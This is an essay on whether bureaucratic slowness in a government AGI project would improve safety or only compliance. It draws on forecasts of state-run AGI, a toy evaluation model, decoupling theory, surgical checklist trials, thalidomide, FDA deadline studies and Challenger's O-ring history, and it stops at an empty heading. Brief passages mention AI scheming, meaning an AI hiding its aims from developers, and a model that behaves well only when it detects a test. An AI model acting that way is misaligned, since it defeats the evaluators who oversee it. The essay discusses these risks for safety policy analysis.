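# Whether Bureaucratic Slowness in AI Development Produces Safety or Only Compliance

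## The claim that slowness buys safety

Private companies build today's most capable AI models, but several writers on AI policy expect governments to step in before those companies reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Some expect one government to own or direct the whole effort. A state-run AGI project might well be slow, because staff would wait for security clearances, buyers would follow procurement rules, and committees would require documents before anyone switched a system on. The delay could count against such a project, but some people hope it would also allow more time to discover that the system is dangerous before anyone uses it.

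The claim that slowness buys safety conflates delay, evaluation, compliance and safety, which can occur separately. A slow project could end up safer, or it could end up late and compliant but no safer. Bureaucratic delay is the time that approvals, paperwork, procurement, clearances and reviews add to a project, whether or not anybody examines the system meanwhile. Evaluation is work that could reveal a danger, such as testing, analysis or inspection. Compliance means having completed the steps that a rule requires, and safety means a lower chance that the system causes serious harm, regardless of compliance.

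### Where the claim comes from

Leopold Aschenbrenner made a prominent forecast of a state-run project in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, though not necessarily through literal nationalisation. He thought the companies might merge their efforts more or less voluntarily and work for the Pentagon roughly as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does, with a few hundred core researchers moving to a secure site.

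Aschenbrenner's case for a government project does not rely on slowness. He wants the computing cluster built at record speed, and he expects the work ahead to be more like fighting a war than "pushing some safety standards through a bureaucracy." But he does want the project's leaders to be able to pause deliberately. If they are far enough ahead of China, they can "spend some of our lead" on safety problems. In his example, safety measurements have become ambiguous, and intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) and is racing ahead. The leaders must decide whether to delay the next training run for three months. He admits that he is not confident a government would handle this competently.

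Aschenbrenner also describes ordinary bureaucratic delay in the early American work on the atomic bomb. After Albert Einstein's letter to the president in 1939, officials formed an Advisory Committee on Uranium, but little happened. The physicist Enrico Fermi waited months to get about $6,000 for his research. His colleague Leo Szilard believed that slow officials had delayed the project by at least a year, and nobody in Aschenbrenner's account used that time to study the bomb's hazards.

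*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, considers whether to centralise development by merging the existing projects or shutting down all but the leading one. Hadshar and Davidson reason that pooling every project's computing power should speed up American development, but that bureaucracy, the loss of innovation that comes with fewer projects, and Chinese countermeasures such as a blockade of Taiwan might slow it down.

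They treat this slowness as a disadvantage, because the further ahead the US is, the less it needs to race and the longer it can pause during what they consider the crucial period, between human-level and superintelligent AI. Going faster now could therefore allow more caution later. They add that a project founded to beat China might find it politically harder to pause, even with a bigger lead. Their best guess, which they call very uncertain, is that centralising would be bad overall, mostly because it would concentrate power.

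When Davidson and Hadshar posted the note on the forum LessWrong, one commenter wrote that they had missed the most important consideration, which was that centralisation would probably slow capabilities progress massively. (A later comment credits this view to John Wentworth.) The commenter did not say why this mattered, but Davidson took the commenter to mean that slower progress "would buy us more time to solve alignment", the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Davidson granted that the note had treated bureaucracy only as a threat to the American lead. He still did not favour bureaucracy that slows work down and lowers competence "in a non-targeted way", because he expected a lot to depend on people competently choosing which risks to work on, but he called the other position reasonable.

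The commenters also argued about whether centralised projects are slow. One asked whether central control had slowed the American nuclear programme. Someone replied that the Manhattan Project is a poor comparison, since almost no Western group was working on a bomb before it, and that nuclear fusion is a better one. On this account, many fusion projects were learning quickly in the 1960s, but progress became very slow after one faction won the funding for a single large tokamak, a doughnut-shaped machine that confines hot plasma with magnets. Another commenter objected that the necessary magnets, materials and electronics did not exist in the 1960s, so fusion's difficulty more likely led to centralisation than the reverse. They did not settle the question. Even if centralisation did slow fusion, it did so by ending the search for alternatives, and that kind of slowness gives nobody extra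 time to check anything.

A different commenter made what seems a better argument for a single project. If its researchers saw early signs of scheming, where an AI hides its real aims from its developers, they could study them at length before going any further. Several competing projects could do the same only under strong oversight, and the commenter expected most of the technical talent to stay with the projects instead of joining the overseers. This argument is about who can halt development, and it applies to a fast project as much as to a slow one. The commenter thought it left unclear whether centralising would speed up or slow down development, and the person replying guessed that it would speed things up.

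It is uncertain whether anyone would use the power to halt. One commenter expected the Trump administration to appoint somebody who neither understood nor cared about the dangers. The 2026 forum post *misaligned incentives in pause scenarios* accepts the idea of a pause but objects to running it through politics and central regulation, arguing that such plans ignore the damage that incompetence and bad incentives do.

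### Four links and a small model

Delay prevents harm only if it occurs, somebody evaluates the system during it, the evaluation finds the danger, and the finding changes what the people in charge decide. The argument about fusion concerns only whether delay occurs. Davidson's worry about competence concerns what evaluators would do with the time and how well they would do it. The case for a project that can stop and investigate rests mainly on whether the finding would change the decision.

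A toy model shows how much each link matters. It is an illustration with invented numbers and comes from none of the works cited here. Suppose that a system has one serious flaw, and that evaluators have a constant rate *r* of finding it per day of work. The chance that they have still missed it after *t* days of evaluation is then e^(−*rt*). If the project loses *T* days to delay but people spend only a share *f* of them on evaluation, the days that count are *fT*. Finally, let *a* be the chance that decision-makers act on a finding. Then:

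chance of averting harm = *a*(1 − e^(−*rfT*))

With *r* = 0.02, evaluators need 50 days on average to find the flaw, and the formula gives these results:

| Days of delay (*T*) | Share spent on evaluation (*f*) | Chance that a finding changes the decision (*a*) | Chance of averting harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1 | 0.9 | 75% |
| 90 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 15% |
| 9 | 1 | 0.9 | 15% |
| 90 | 1 | 0.2 | 17% |
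| 180 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 27% |

A 90-day delay with a tenth of the time spent on evaluation is worth as much as nine days of full-time evaluation. At that rate, a project would need 900 days to reach the 75% that 90 days of full-time evaluation provides. More time also cannot raise the chance of averting harm above *a*. If managers ignore four findings out of five, that chance stays below 20% however long the evaluators have.

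The formula can also account for Davidson's objection. Suppose the bureaucracy that causes the delay also drives away good evaluators or restricts their work, so that *r* falls by half, to 0.01. Even if they spend all 90 days on evaluation, the chance drops from 75% to 53%, and the project needs another 90 days to get back to 75%.

The formula's most serious omission is what rivals do during the delay. If a competitor releases an equally dangerous system on day 60, finding a flaw in the project's own system on day 70 may protect nobody. Less obviously, delay uses up the project's lead over rivals, which can't be used again. If Hadshar and Davidson are right about when a pause would be most valuable, 90 days lost to procurement early on may be unavailable for testing later. The formula gives idle delay a value of zero, but the true value could easily be negative.

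Centralisation might remove some of those rivals. One commenter compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn of safe and dangerous balls. More projects mean more draws, and the commenter wanted few draws, with careful inspection of each ball. One of the note's authors answered that more projects also mean more attempts at alignment, and that they worried more about a single misaligned system with no powerful rivals than about a misaligned system among aligned ones.

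Assuming a constant rate *r* also favors the claim that slowness buys safety. Testers tend to find the easy flaws early, and a model that behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test may have a flaw for which *r* is close to zero. More days of the same testing would then hardly help. *a* is also unlikely to stay fixed as the delay gets longer. Managers who have promised a date get less patient as it slips, and they may grow used to warnings that have so far come to nothing, a process that the sociologist Diane Vaughan named the normalization of deviance.

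### Decoupling

All of this assumes that one can tell how much evaluation a project does. That is often hard from outside, because a project can complete every required step while doing very little evaluation. Sociologists use the term "decoupling" when required steps are followed without securing their intended outcome, an idea that goes back to *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977).

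John Meyer and Brian Rowan proposed that organisations adopt many of their departments, procedures and plans because laws, professions and public opinion treat them as marks of a properly run organisation. Having them brings legitimacy and money, whether or not they help with the work. Meyer and Rowan wanted to explain why researchers who looked inside organisations kept finding broken rules, decisions that nobody carried out, and inspections too vague to control anything, when the usual theory held that formal structures exist to coordinate the work.

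General rules often fit particular work badly, though, and close inspection would record the misfit. So organisations let daily work drift away from the formal structure and turn inspection into a ceremony. In Meyer and Rowan's examples, hospitals treat patients but try to ignore data on cure rates, and schools produce students but play down measures of what they have learned. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government agencies accept credentials and vague goals at face value, because that is more stable than checking.

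They expected this mostly where people use uncertain methods to produce things that are hard to appraise, as in schools, research and development units, and government bureaucracies. A state-run AGI project would be a research and development unit inside a government bureaucracy. They also remarked that US federal authorities had usually evaluated only the social programmes they did not fully control. If that habit carried over, a government would scrutinise an AI project less once it owned it.

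Meyer and Rowan's paper is theoretical and offers propositions for others to test. They took no position on whether decoupled organisations do worse overall. They thought that shared confidence could commit people to doing good work behind the ceremony, and that this confidence was "in no way fraudulent".

Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell argued in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012) that this picture had become incomplete. Scholars had generally understood decoupling as a gap between policy and practice, in which an organisation has a rule and does not follow it. Bromley and Powell thought that a gap between means and ends, in which people follow the rule but doing so does little for the goal, was now more common and mattered more. An AI developer has the first kind of gap if its staff skip a required test for dangerous capabilities, and the second if they run the test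 faithfully but it cannot detect the capability. In the toy model, skipping the test lowers *f* and running a useless one lowers *r*, but the file looks complete in both cases.

According to Bromley and Powell, organisations that monitor activities whose connection to the goal is unclear develop more complicated internal structures, reform themselves perpetually, and often divert resources from their core goals. That should worry anyone who takes comfort in a lengthy review process, because it may have grown lengthy only because nobody knows which parts of it work.

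### The surgical safety checklist

Measured by deaths, a required procedure in surgery succeeded in one setting and disappointed in another. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested a 19-item World Health Organization checklist in eight hospitals, in Toronto, New Delhi, Amman, Auckland, Manila, London, Seattle and Ifakara in Tanzania. The surgical team goes through it aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision, and before the patient leaves the room. Team members introduce themselves by name and role, the surgeon says how much blood loss to expect, and at the end a nurse confirms the needle and sponge counts.

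The researchers followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths in hospital within 30 days of surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. The fall in deaths was clearest in the four hospitals in poorer countries, where the rate dropped from 2.1% to 1.0%. In the four hospitals in richer countries it dropped from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could be due to chance, although complications there fell significantly.

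The study had no control group, so other changes at those hospitals during the same months could have contributed. The hospitals also got much more than a checklist. Each had a local investigator in charge, the backing of its administration and a full-time data collector. Haynes and colleagues told the local investigators where their hospital was falling short, trained them by video and teleconference, and visited every site.

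Ontario then provided a much larger test. From July 2010 the province's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. The mandate did not require them to use one, but every hospital in the later analysis had adopted a checklist by September 2010. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, studied 101 hospitals. They compared 109,341 operations from a three-month period ending three months before hospitals adopted the checklist with 106,370 from a three-month period starting three months after.

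Adjusted for differences between the patients, the risk of death in hospital or within 30 days fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a change that was not statistically significant. Complications went from 3.86% to 3.82%. Six hospitals had significantly fewer complications afterwards, and three had significantly more. Almost all of the 97 large community hospitals reported compliance of 99% or 100%, though those figures date from 2013, after the operations in the study.

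The data are consistent with anything from a fall of about a fifth in the odds of death to a very slight rise, so they don't prove that the checklist did nothing. They rule out a fall close to the halving at the eight hospitals, at least for Ontario in those months.

Defenders of the checklist replied that the Ontario rollout was not a fair test. They said that three to six months is too soon to judge a change in how surgical teams talk to each other, and that how a hospital introduces the change matters a great deal. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health wrote an editorial to accompany the study, and The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* reported his doubts about the hospitals' own figures. He has a point. In the eight pilot hospitals, despite training and support, staff carried out all six of the safety measures that the researchers tracked for only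 57% of patients, up from 34%. The six measures differ from a completed checklist, but reported compliance of 99% or 100% across a whole province still looks odd compared with that figure.

The objection about time is weaker, since Urbach and colleagues tried longer and shorter periods and got similar results. The evidence on depth is mixed. Of the 101 hospitals, 97 had used a special intervention or educational programme to introduce the checklist, but Urbach and colleagues noted that the only other studies to match the original gains had involved team training or a broader safety system with several checklists.

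Training does not guarantee the result either. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a 2016 review of 25 studies, includes an American programme of team training, monitoring and coaching in which infections after colorectal surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, while deaths stayed at about 1%. In a British study of 965 orthopaedic patients, staff had a training video and group sessions, but neither deaths nor complications fell significantly. Later studies do not have much stronger designs. The 13 in *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a 2024 review, are before-and-after comparisons, cohort studies and one longitudinal study, and none is a randomised trial.

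Ontario's results have two possible explanations. Staff may have ticked the boxes without having the conversations, as Leape's doubts suggest, or they may have had the conversations but saved few lives because the hospitals were already fairly safe. The compliance rates that the ministry published are consistent with both explanations, since a hospital would report 100% whether a nurse filled in the form after the patient had left or the team did every item properly to little effect.

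## Drug approval: when review time caught a danger

The strongest case for slow review is probably thalidomide, a sedative that sold widely in Europe from about 1957 but that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept off the American market. The trade outlet PMLive reports that the drug caused birth defects in more than 10,000 children in 46 countries, but only 17 in the United States. Ontario's compliance rates provide little information about what surgical teams did, but the FDA's reviewer left her own account of what she asked for and when. Her account helps to separate the effect of her work from the effect of the time that passed.

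### Thalidomide and the sixty-day clock

The William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati applied to sell thalidomide on 12 September 1960. According to Warsh (2018), the application contained glowing reports from Europe, so the FDA treated it as routine and gave it to its newest medical officer, Frances Oldham Kelsey. She had started work six weeks earlier. Kelsey recalled in *Autobiographical Reflections* that her supervisors thought a sleeping pill would be an easy first assignment.

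The law gave Kelsey sixty days to review the application. If the FDA didn't object in that time, the drug was approved automatically and the company could start selling it. Kelsey had heard that this had once happened by oversight. A reviewer who wanted more time had to tell the company that its application was incomplete and specify what was missing. Colleagues considered it unsporting to hold back an objection for the next deadline. Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* recounts that Kelsey learned from another doctor, Barbara Moulton, that she could declare an application incomplete, and sent Merrell her letter on 10 November, just as her time ran out.

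Kelsey and the two scientists who reviewed the application with her all found problems. The chemist, Lee Geismar, could read German and caught mistakes in Merrell's translations of the original studies. The pharmacologist, Jiro Oyama, questioned how well the body absorbed the drug. Animals could swallow large doses without ill effects, but they absorbed thalidomide poorly, so those tests may have shown little about its safety. Kelsey reviewed about thirty doctors' reports, most of which read more like testimonials than studies. She also showed the application to her husband, a pharmacologist at the National Institutes of Health. UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* quotes him calling one section "meaningless pseudoscientific jargon apparently intended to impress chemically unsophisticated readers."

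WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) explains that at this point Kelsey thought only that Merrell had not shown thalidomide to be safe. She did not necessarily believe it was dangerous. Merrell sent more studies, and she rejected those too.

Early in 1961 Kelsey came across a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor named Leslie Florence. Some of his patients had developed peripheral neuritis, a painful tingling in the arms and feet, after taking thalidomide for a long time. The journal had printed the letter on 31 December, but the issue took about a month to reach the FDA, a delay Kelsey thought was due to a mail strike. The nerve damage could be severe and possibly permanent, which seemed wrong for a simple sleeping pill.

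The FDA wrote to Merrell at once for more evidence. Merrell's representative, Joseph Murray, had already seen the report but had not mentioned it during several phone calls with Kelsey. He went to Europe to investigate and returned with the theory that the effect was not very serious and might be caused by a poor diet. Kelsey asked for documentation and told him to contact the American investigators who had kept patients on the drug for a long time. She believed these inquiries turned up several more cases. In May she wrote to Murray that Merrell had apparently known of the nerve damage without disclosing it forthrightly.

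The nerve damage also led her to ask about pregnancy. Doctors had recently learned that newborns could not break down some drugs as adults do, and that certain hormones given to prevent miscarriage had masculinised baby girls. A few months of thalidomide could injure an adult's nerves, and a fetus might be exposed for up to nine months. Merrell had studied the drug only in late pregnancy and would not do a longer study, though it offered to put a warning on the label. In September 1961 the company brought in its own investigators to argue its case to the FDA. By Kelsey's account, their criticism stopped when someone asked whether the drug was safe in pregnancy, because they realised they had no data.

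Murray wanted the drug on sale by Christmas, apparently the best season for sedatives, but he had already missed one Christmas and was about to miss another. On 30 November 1961 he told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide because of a possible link to birth defects. Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962.

### What the time did and what Kelsey did

The news from Germany arrived 444 days after the application, more than seven times the normal legal period for a decision. Without the letter of 10 November, Merrell could have started selling thalidomide about a year before anyone at the FDA heard of the birth defects. Even Florence's letter would have come too late to prevent approval, and Kelsey recalled that withdrawing an approved application was "quite a tedious procedure".

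But nobody at the FDA discovered that thalidomide causes birth defects. Kelsey admitted that the news greatly surprised her, and described the agency's objections as largely theoretical. She had asked the right question about pregnancy, but nobody ran the study that could have answered it, and she remained more worried about nerve damage than about harm to the fetus. The FDA had accepted disclaimers about pregnancy on other drugs, so a somewhat more cooperative company might well have won approval in autumn 1961 with a warning on the label.

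At the FDA, evaluation caused the delay, whereas the simplest hope about delay is that it leaves time for evaluation. The reviewers found specific gaps in the application, which gave them legal grounds to refuse it, and the decisive evidence arrived from elsewhere while they were refusing. Slow processing alone would not have had this effect, because an application left unread for sixty days would have been approved automatically.

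That evidence came from patients in Germany and other countries where thalidomide was already on sale. If every regulator had held the drug back, the FDA might have learned much less during the 444 days. A state-run AGI project that was ahead of all its rivals would have no foreign users to learn from, and would have to find its system's dangers itself.

Some of the waiting was also unnecessary. European companies had recognised the nerve damage before Florence's letter appeared, and it was the main reason Germany had stopped selling thalidomide without a prescription. Kelsey believed that European labels already carried a warning when Merrell applied. The FDA did not know this, because it had little contact with regulators abroad. With a few phone calls in September 1960, Kelsey might have learned what she found by chance in a journal months later.

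### The patients who got the drug anyway

Without approval, Merrell could not sell thalidomide, but it still gave the drug to doctors for research. When Kelsey asked for a list of these doctors, she received thirty or forty names, though there were over 1,000. Merrell's salesmen had told many of them that approval was imminent and that they need not bother much with records. Many patients did not know the drug was experimental.

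The FDA found this out slowly. Merrell's first warning, in December 1961, went only to a limited group of doctors, and the agency assumed that no other doctors had supplies. In early April 1962 Kelsey and a colleague visited Helen Taussig, a heart specialist at Johns Hopkins University who had just spent about six weeks examining affected children in Germany. The FDA asked Merrell for a complete list on 11 April, more than four months after the news from Germany, and the company did not report a completed recall until July.

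Kelsey counted 17 affected births in the United States. The FDA linked ten of them to drugs from these trials. In the other seven, the mother had obtained thalidomide overseas. Kelsey did not claim that the count was complete, and it leaves out miscarriages and stillbirths.

The missing information may even have slowed the discovery in Germany. H. Weicker, who had noticed the rise in deformities there, asked American medical centres whether they had seen one too. Only Cincinnati, Merrell's home city, reported any cases. Weicker had been led to believe that Americans could buy thalidomide, so he took the lack of cases elsewhere as evidence that it was not the cause. If he had known that the drug was not on general sale in the United States, the same pattern would have clearly implicated it.

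Congress passed new drug laws almost immediately after the scandal. The laws and the regulations that followed in 1963 required companies to send the FDA safety information before testing a drug on people, to name their investigators, and to report alarming side effects at once. Doctors also had to get patients' consent. These rules closed a gap that a longer review would have left open, because Merrell could hand out the drug for as long as the FDA was reviewing its application.

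### Approvals close to a deadline

One reviewer's success does not show that slower review is safer in general. Statistical studies of that question rely on deadlines set later. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay fees that fund the FDA's reviewers, and the agency commits to finishing most reviews on time. The target was six months for priority drugs, which promise a significant improvement over existing treatments, and 12 months, later cut to ten, for standard ones. Missing a deadline no longer results in automatic approval, as it did in 1960, but the agency risks losing money.

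In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that drugs approved shortly before these deadlines later had more safety problems than other drugs. FDA officials disputed the finding. Using a longer run of data, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) first confirmed in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* that approvals cluster near the deadlines. For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, the chance of approval was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and it dropped sharply by the eighth. There was no such peak before the deadlines existed.

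Carpenter and colleagues then took 337 new drugs from the years after 1992 and compared those approved in the last two months before a deadline with the rest, adjusting for the disease, the company's experience, priority status and the year. The odds that the FDA later added a black-box warning, its most prominent safety warning, were 3.3 times as high for the drugs approved near a deadline. The odds of withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.9 times as high. Withdrawals are rare, though, and the reported standard error implies that the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5 to 32.

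They suggest that the problem arises at the end of a review, when FDA staff settle the wording of the label and may consult outside advisers. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, staff complained of rushing to finalise labels. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were also less likely to go before an advisory committee. If this is right, the harm comes from schedule pressure rather than from a short review as such. A standard drug approved in the tenth month has spent longer under review than one approved in the seventh, but its last two weeks of review may have been more rushed.

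The FDA's side disputed the new analysis too. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli objected that it left out obvious confounding variables and that the data contained "several clear errors". When they reran the analysis with corrected data and more controls, they found the relationship was neither robust nor statistically significant. In a later study of more than 200 drugs, reported by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, FDA officials again found that closeness to the deadline did not predict warnings or withdrawals. Only 11 of the drugs were withdrawn and 30 received boxed warnings, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

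FDA officials have an interest in defending their agency's decisions, but they also know its records better than outsiders do. The result still deserves caution because it depends so much on which cases and controls are included. The officials argued that a review before sale cannot detect these problems. If they are right, neither rushing the review nor spending another year on the same file would make much difference to safety, because the danger shows up only when many more people take the drug.

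In an independent study, Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2017) examined deadlines and total review time for 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. About a third of the drugs had a safety event after approval. The findings on speed appear to conflict. According to the abstract, reproduced in PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*, drugs approved close to a deadline had 1.90 times the rate of safety events of other drugs, but drugs reviewed in under 200 days had only 0.46 times the rate.

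The two results are compatible because the length of a review is different from how close it ends to its deadline. A priority drug approved after 100 days had a short review that ended well before the 180-day deadline. A standard drug approved on day 295 of 300 had a long review that was probably rushed at the end. Some drugs have both a short review and an approval close to the deadline, such as a priority drug approved on day 175. If the two ratios multiply, such a drug would have about 0.87 times the usual rate of safety events, which is close to normal.

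Review length depends heavily on the kind of application. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the target date largely explained why some of the FDA's initial reviews took longer than others. According to Flatland, Downing and colleagues suggested that some drugs get through quickly because their evidence of safety is clearer. Drugs with less clear evidence would then take longer to review and cause more safety problems afterwards, and the slow review would be a result of the doubt about their safety. The same could be true of approvals near deadlines, if reviewers need every available day for the hardest cases. No one assigned drugs to fast or slow review at random, so neither ratio shows what would happen if the FDA gave the same drug another three months. The safety events ranged from fairly minor to serious, and only three of the drugs were withdrawn.

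Comparing approvals by date avoids part of this problem. The time of year does not make a drug more dangerous, so a rise in harm among December approvals would be harder to blame on the drugs. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that regulators in the US, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea together made 18.6% of their approvals in December, more than double the average for other months. Approvals also rose at the ends of months and before national holidays. American approvals jumped in the week before Thanksgiving, and those in the Asian countries before Lunar New Year, but neither jumped before the other's holiday.

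Drugs approved in these rushes later had more reports of adverse effects, including hospitalisations and deaths. Drugs approved in December were not chemically more novel than others, and companies did not appear to time their applications for that month. Cohen and colleagues think that regulators were hurrying to finish pending reviews. Reports of adverse effects are an imperfect measure, partly because popular drugs attract more of them, and the drugs may have differed in ways the study did not measure. Still, this seems to be the best evidence that hurried review does harm, and it comes from agencies that had months to examine each drug.

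### What patients lose by waiting

All of this concerns only the harm from approving a drug too soon. Review also harms patients who go without a useful drug while they wait. From the 1970s to the 1990s, critics complained of a "drug lag", saying the FDA was too slow to approve drugs it eventually accepted. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the law passed after thalidomide had harmed patients more through lost or delayed treatments than it had helped them by keeping bad drugs away.

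The median review time fell from 26.6 months before the 1992 law to 9.9 months after another law in 2012, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* links the faster era with more warnings and withdrawals, but does not establish that speed caused them. Some who had pushed for speed came to regret it. Carpenter and colleagues quote an AIDS activist who lamented that campaigners and regulators, with the best intentions, had released toxic drugs without good evidence that they worked.

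A rejected application still means a long wait. *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* (Sacks and Shamsuddin, 2014) examined 302 applications for new drugs. The FDA approved half the first time and another 71 only after the companies resubmitted them, with a median delay of 435 days, almost as long as Kelsey held up thalidomide. It did not approve the remaining 80 during the study.

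Whether such a delay is worthwhile depends on how much good the drug would do in the meantime. Suppose, for illustration, that a new drug would save 1,000 lives a year. If the drug is sound, a delay of 435 days leads to about 1,200 deaths that the drug would have prevented. If a hidden flaw would kill 10,000 people, the delay is worthwhile only if there is at least about a 12% chance that the drug has such a flaw and that the extra time prevents the deaths. For a drug that would save ten lives a year, a chance of about 0.12% would be enough.

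Cohen and colleagues estimate roughly that rushed review causes between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, but they could not measure the benefits to patients who got the drugs sooner. They accept that if regulators are usually too cautious, rushing might do more good than harm. Even then, they point out, it would make no sense to relax the standard only for drugs that happen to be approved at the end of the year. They suggest spreading approvals more evenly, or giving some drugs from busy periods a further review before release.

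Delaying thalidomide probably did little harm, because Americans already had other sleeping pills. It may have done some, because many people overdosed on barbiturates, a common type of sedative, and Merrell argued that thalidomide was safer. Kelsey saw "a grain of truth" in this, since most people could survive swallowing many thalidomide tablets, but she did not think it outweighed what nobody yet knew about the drug. But she thought the benefit could justify the risk for leprosy, for which thalidomide later became one of the main treatments.

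## Challenger and Columbia: what NASA's reviews caught and missed

NASA's own tests produced the first evidence of the flaw that destroyed the Space Shuttle *Challenger* more than eight years before the accident, whereas the FDA learned from doctors abroad what thalidomide did to babies. Engineers measured the flaw, wrote memos about it and presented it at formal reviews, but the Shuttle kept flying. On 28 January 1986, hot gas leaked through a joint in *Challenger*'s right booster rocket, and the Shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Seventeen years later, a different kind of damage that NASA had also grown used to destroyed *Columbia* and killed all seven of its crew.

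### The path to a launch

Every Shuttle launch went through four levels of review. At Level IV, contractors certified in writing that their hardware was ready. At Level III, project managers at NASA's field centres reviewed those certifications and sent their own to the Level II programme manager at the Johnson Space Center. About two weeks before launch, NASA's associate administrator for space flight chaired the final Flight Readiness Review, at Level I. Forty-eight hours before launch, a Mission Management Team took over, and it met a day before launch to settle open questions. For the booster rockets, the Level IV contractor was Morton Thiokol in Utah, and the Level III managers worked at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama.

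NASA also kept a Critical Items List, which graded parts by what would happen if they failed. A part whose failure could destroy the vehicle was "Criticality 1" if it had no backup and "Criticality 1R" if it did. Programme rules required most systems to survive a failure safely, so a Criticality 1 part could fly only with a waiver, a formal exemption from the rule. Managers could also attach a launch constraint to an open problem. The Shuttle was then not supposed to fly until someone had solved the problem or given sufficient reason to think it would not recur.

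The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission, found that NASA had followed its review procedures for *Challenger*. The paperwork from the reviews was several inches thick, and none of it mentioned any problem with the seals in the booster joints.

### How damage became acceptable

Each booster was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each of the "field joints", which workers assembled at the launch site, and the second ring was a backup. Thiokol expected the pressure at ignition to tighten the joint. But in a 1977 test that filled a casing with pressurised water, the metal parts bent away from each other, which loosened their squeeze on the rings.

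Thiokol's engineers did not think this would cause significant trouble. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, said leaving the design alone was unacceptable and recommended changing it. He wrote two more memos, which his branch chief signed and sent in 1978 and 1979. The Rogers Commission found no reply to either.

In 1980 a committee examining the Shuttle's fitness to fly asked for full-scale tests of the booster joint, including motor firings across a range of temperatures. NASA answered that existing and scheduled tests were sufficient. It put the joint on the Critical Items List as 1R, the category for critical parts with a backup, even though, according to the same entry, nobody knew whether the second ring would seal once the joint had begun to bend.

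After the second Shuttle flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that hot gas had eroded a primary O-ring by 0.053 inches. No one had expected the gas to touch the rings, but the damage did not come up at the next readiness review. More tests led Marshall's managers to change the rating to Criticality 1 in December 1982, and headquarters approved a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before a launch. Two NASA officials told investigators that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, but the man who signed it denied this. Managers at Marshall and Thiokol kept treating the second ring as a working backup in all but the worst cases.

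Damage to the rings became much more common from early 1984, partly because of a safety check. Workers tested the rings for leaks by pumping air between them, and NASA had raised the air pressure so that the putty shielding the rings could not hide a leak. The higher pressure blew holes in the putty, which let jets of hot gas reach the rings in flight. Rings in the rocket nozzle joints were damaged on 12% of flights when workers tested at 50 pounds per square inch, 56% at 100 pounds and 88% at 200. Engineers at Thiokol and NASA understood the connection but kept the higher pressure because they wanted to be certain that each ring could seal.

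Thiokol justified further flights by estimating that a jet of hot gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of an O-ring. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed, which left a margin of about 5%. In April 1984 NASA headquarters ordered a formal review of the joints. Thiokol was supposed to finish it by the end of May but didn't give its final answer until August 1985.

By then, a flight in April 1985 had shown that the calculation was wrong. The first ring in a nozzle joint never sealed, and gas eroded it by 0.171 inches, almost twice the supposed maximum, then eroded the second ring. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, responded in July with a launch constraint, then waived it for six flights in a row before *Challenger*'s last. He told the Rogers Commission he thought a constraint required showing at each review that the latest damage was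 within past experience.

The constraint applied to the nozzle joint, but a field joint destroyed *Challenger*. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, pointed out to Mulloy that if the erosion estimate was wrong for one joint, it was at least suspect for the other. The managers at Levels I and II did not know the constraint existed.

On 19 August 1985, however, managers from Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters on every known case of erosion. They described the lack of a good second seal in the field joint as the most critical issue, recommended faster work on a remedy, and concluded that it was safe to keep flying in the meantime. The commission thought this briefing was detailed enough that NASA should have fixed the problem before the next flight.

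Work on the remedy went slowly. Thiokol's task force depended on eight to ten engineers, who struggled to get help from the rest of the company. Robert Ebeling, a manager at Thiokol, began his 1 October report with the word "HELP!" and complained, "We are creating more instructional paper than engineering data." In the toy model's terms, paperwork was lowering *r*, the rate at which people could learn about the danger, while launches continued regardless.

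In December a director at Marshall wanted long-standing problems closed, and Thiokol formally asked NASA to close this one. Thiokol engineer Brian Russell had written the memo behind that request while he was still working on a fix. When the commission asked why he wrote it, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that he had rejected the request, but on 23 January 1986, five days before *Challenger* launched, somebody marked the problem as closed in Marshall's tracking system.

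### The night before the launch

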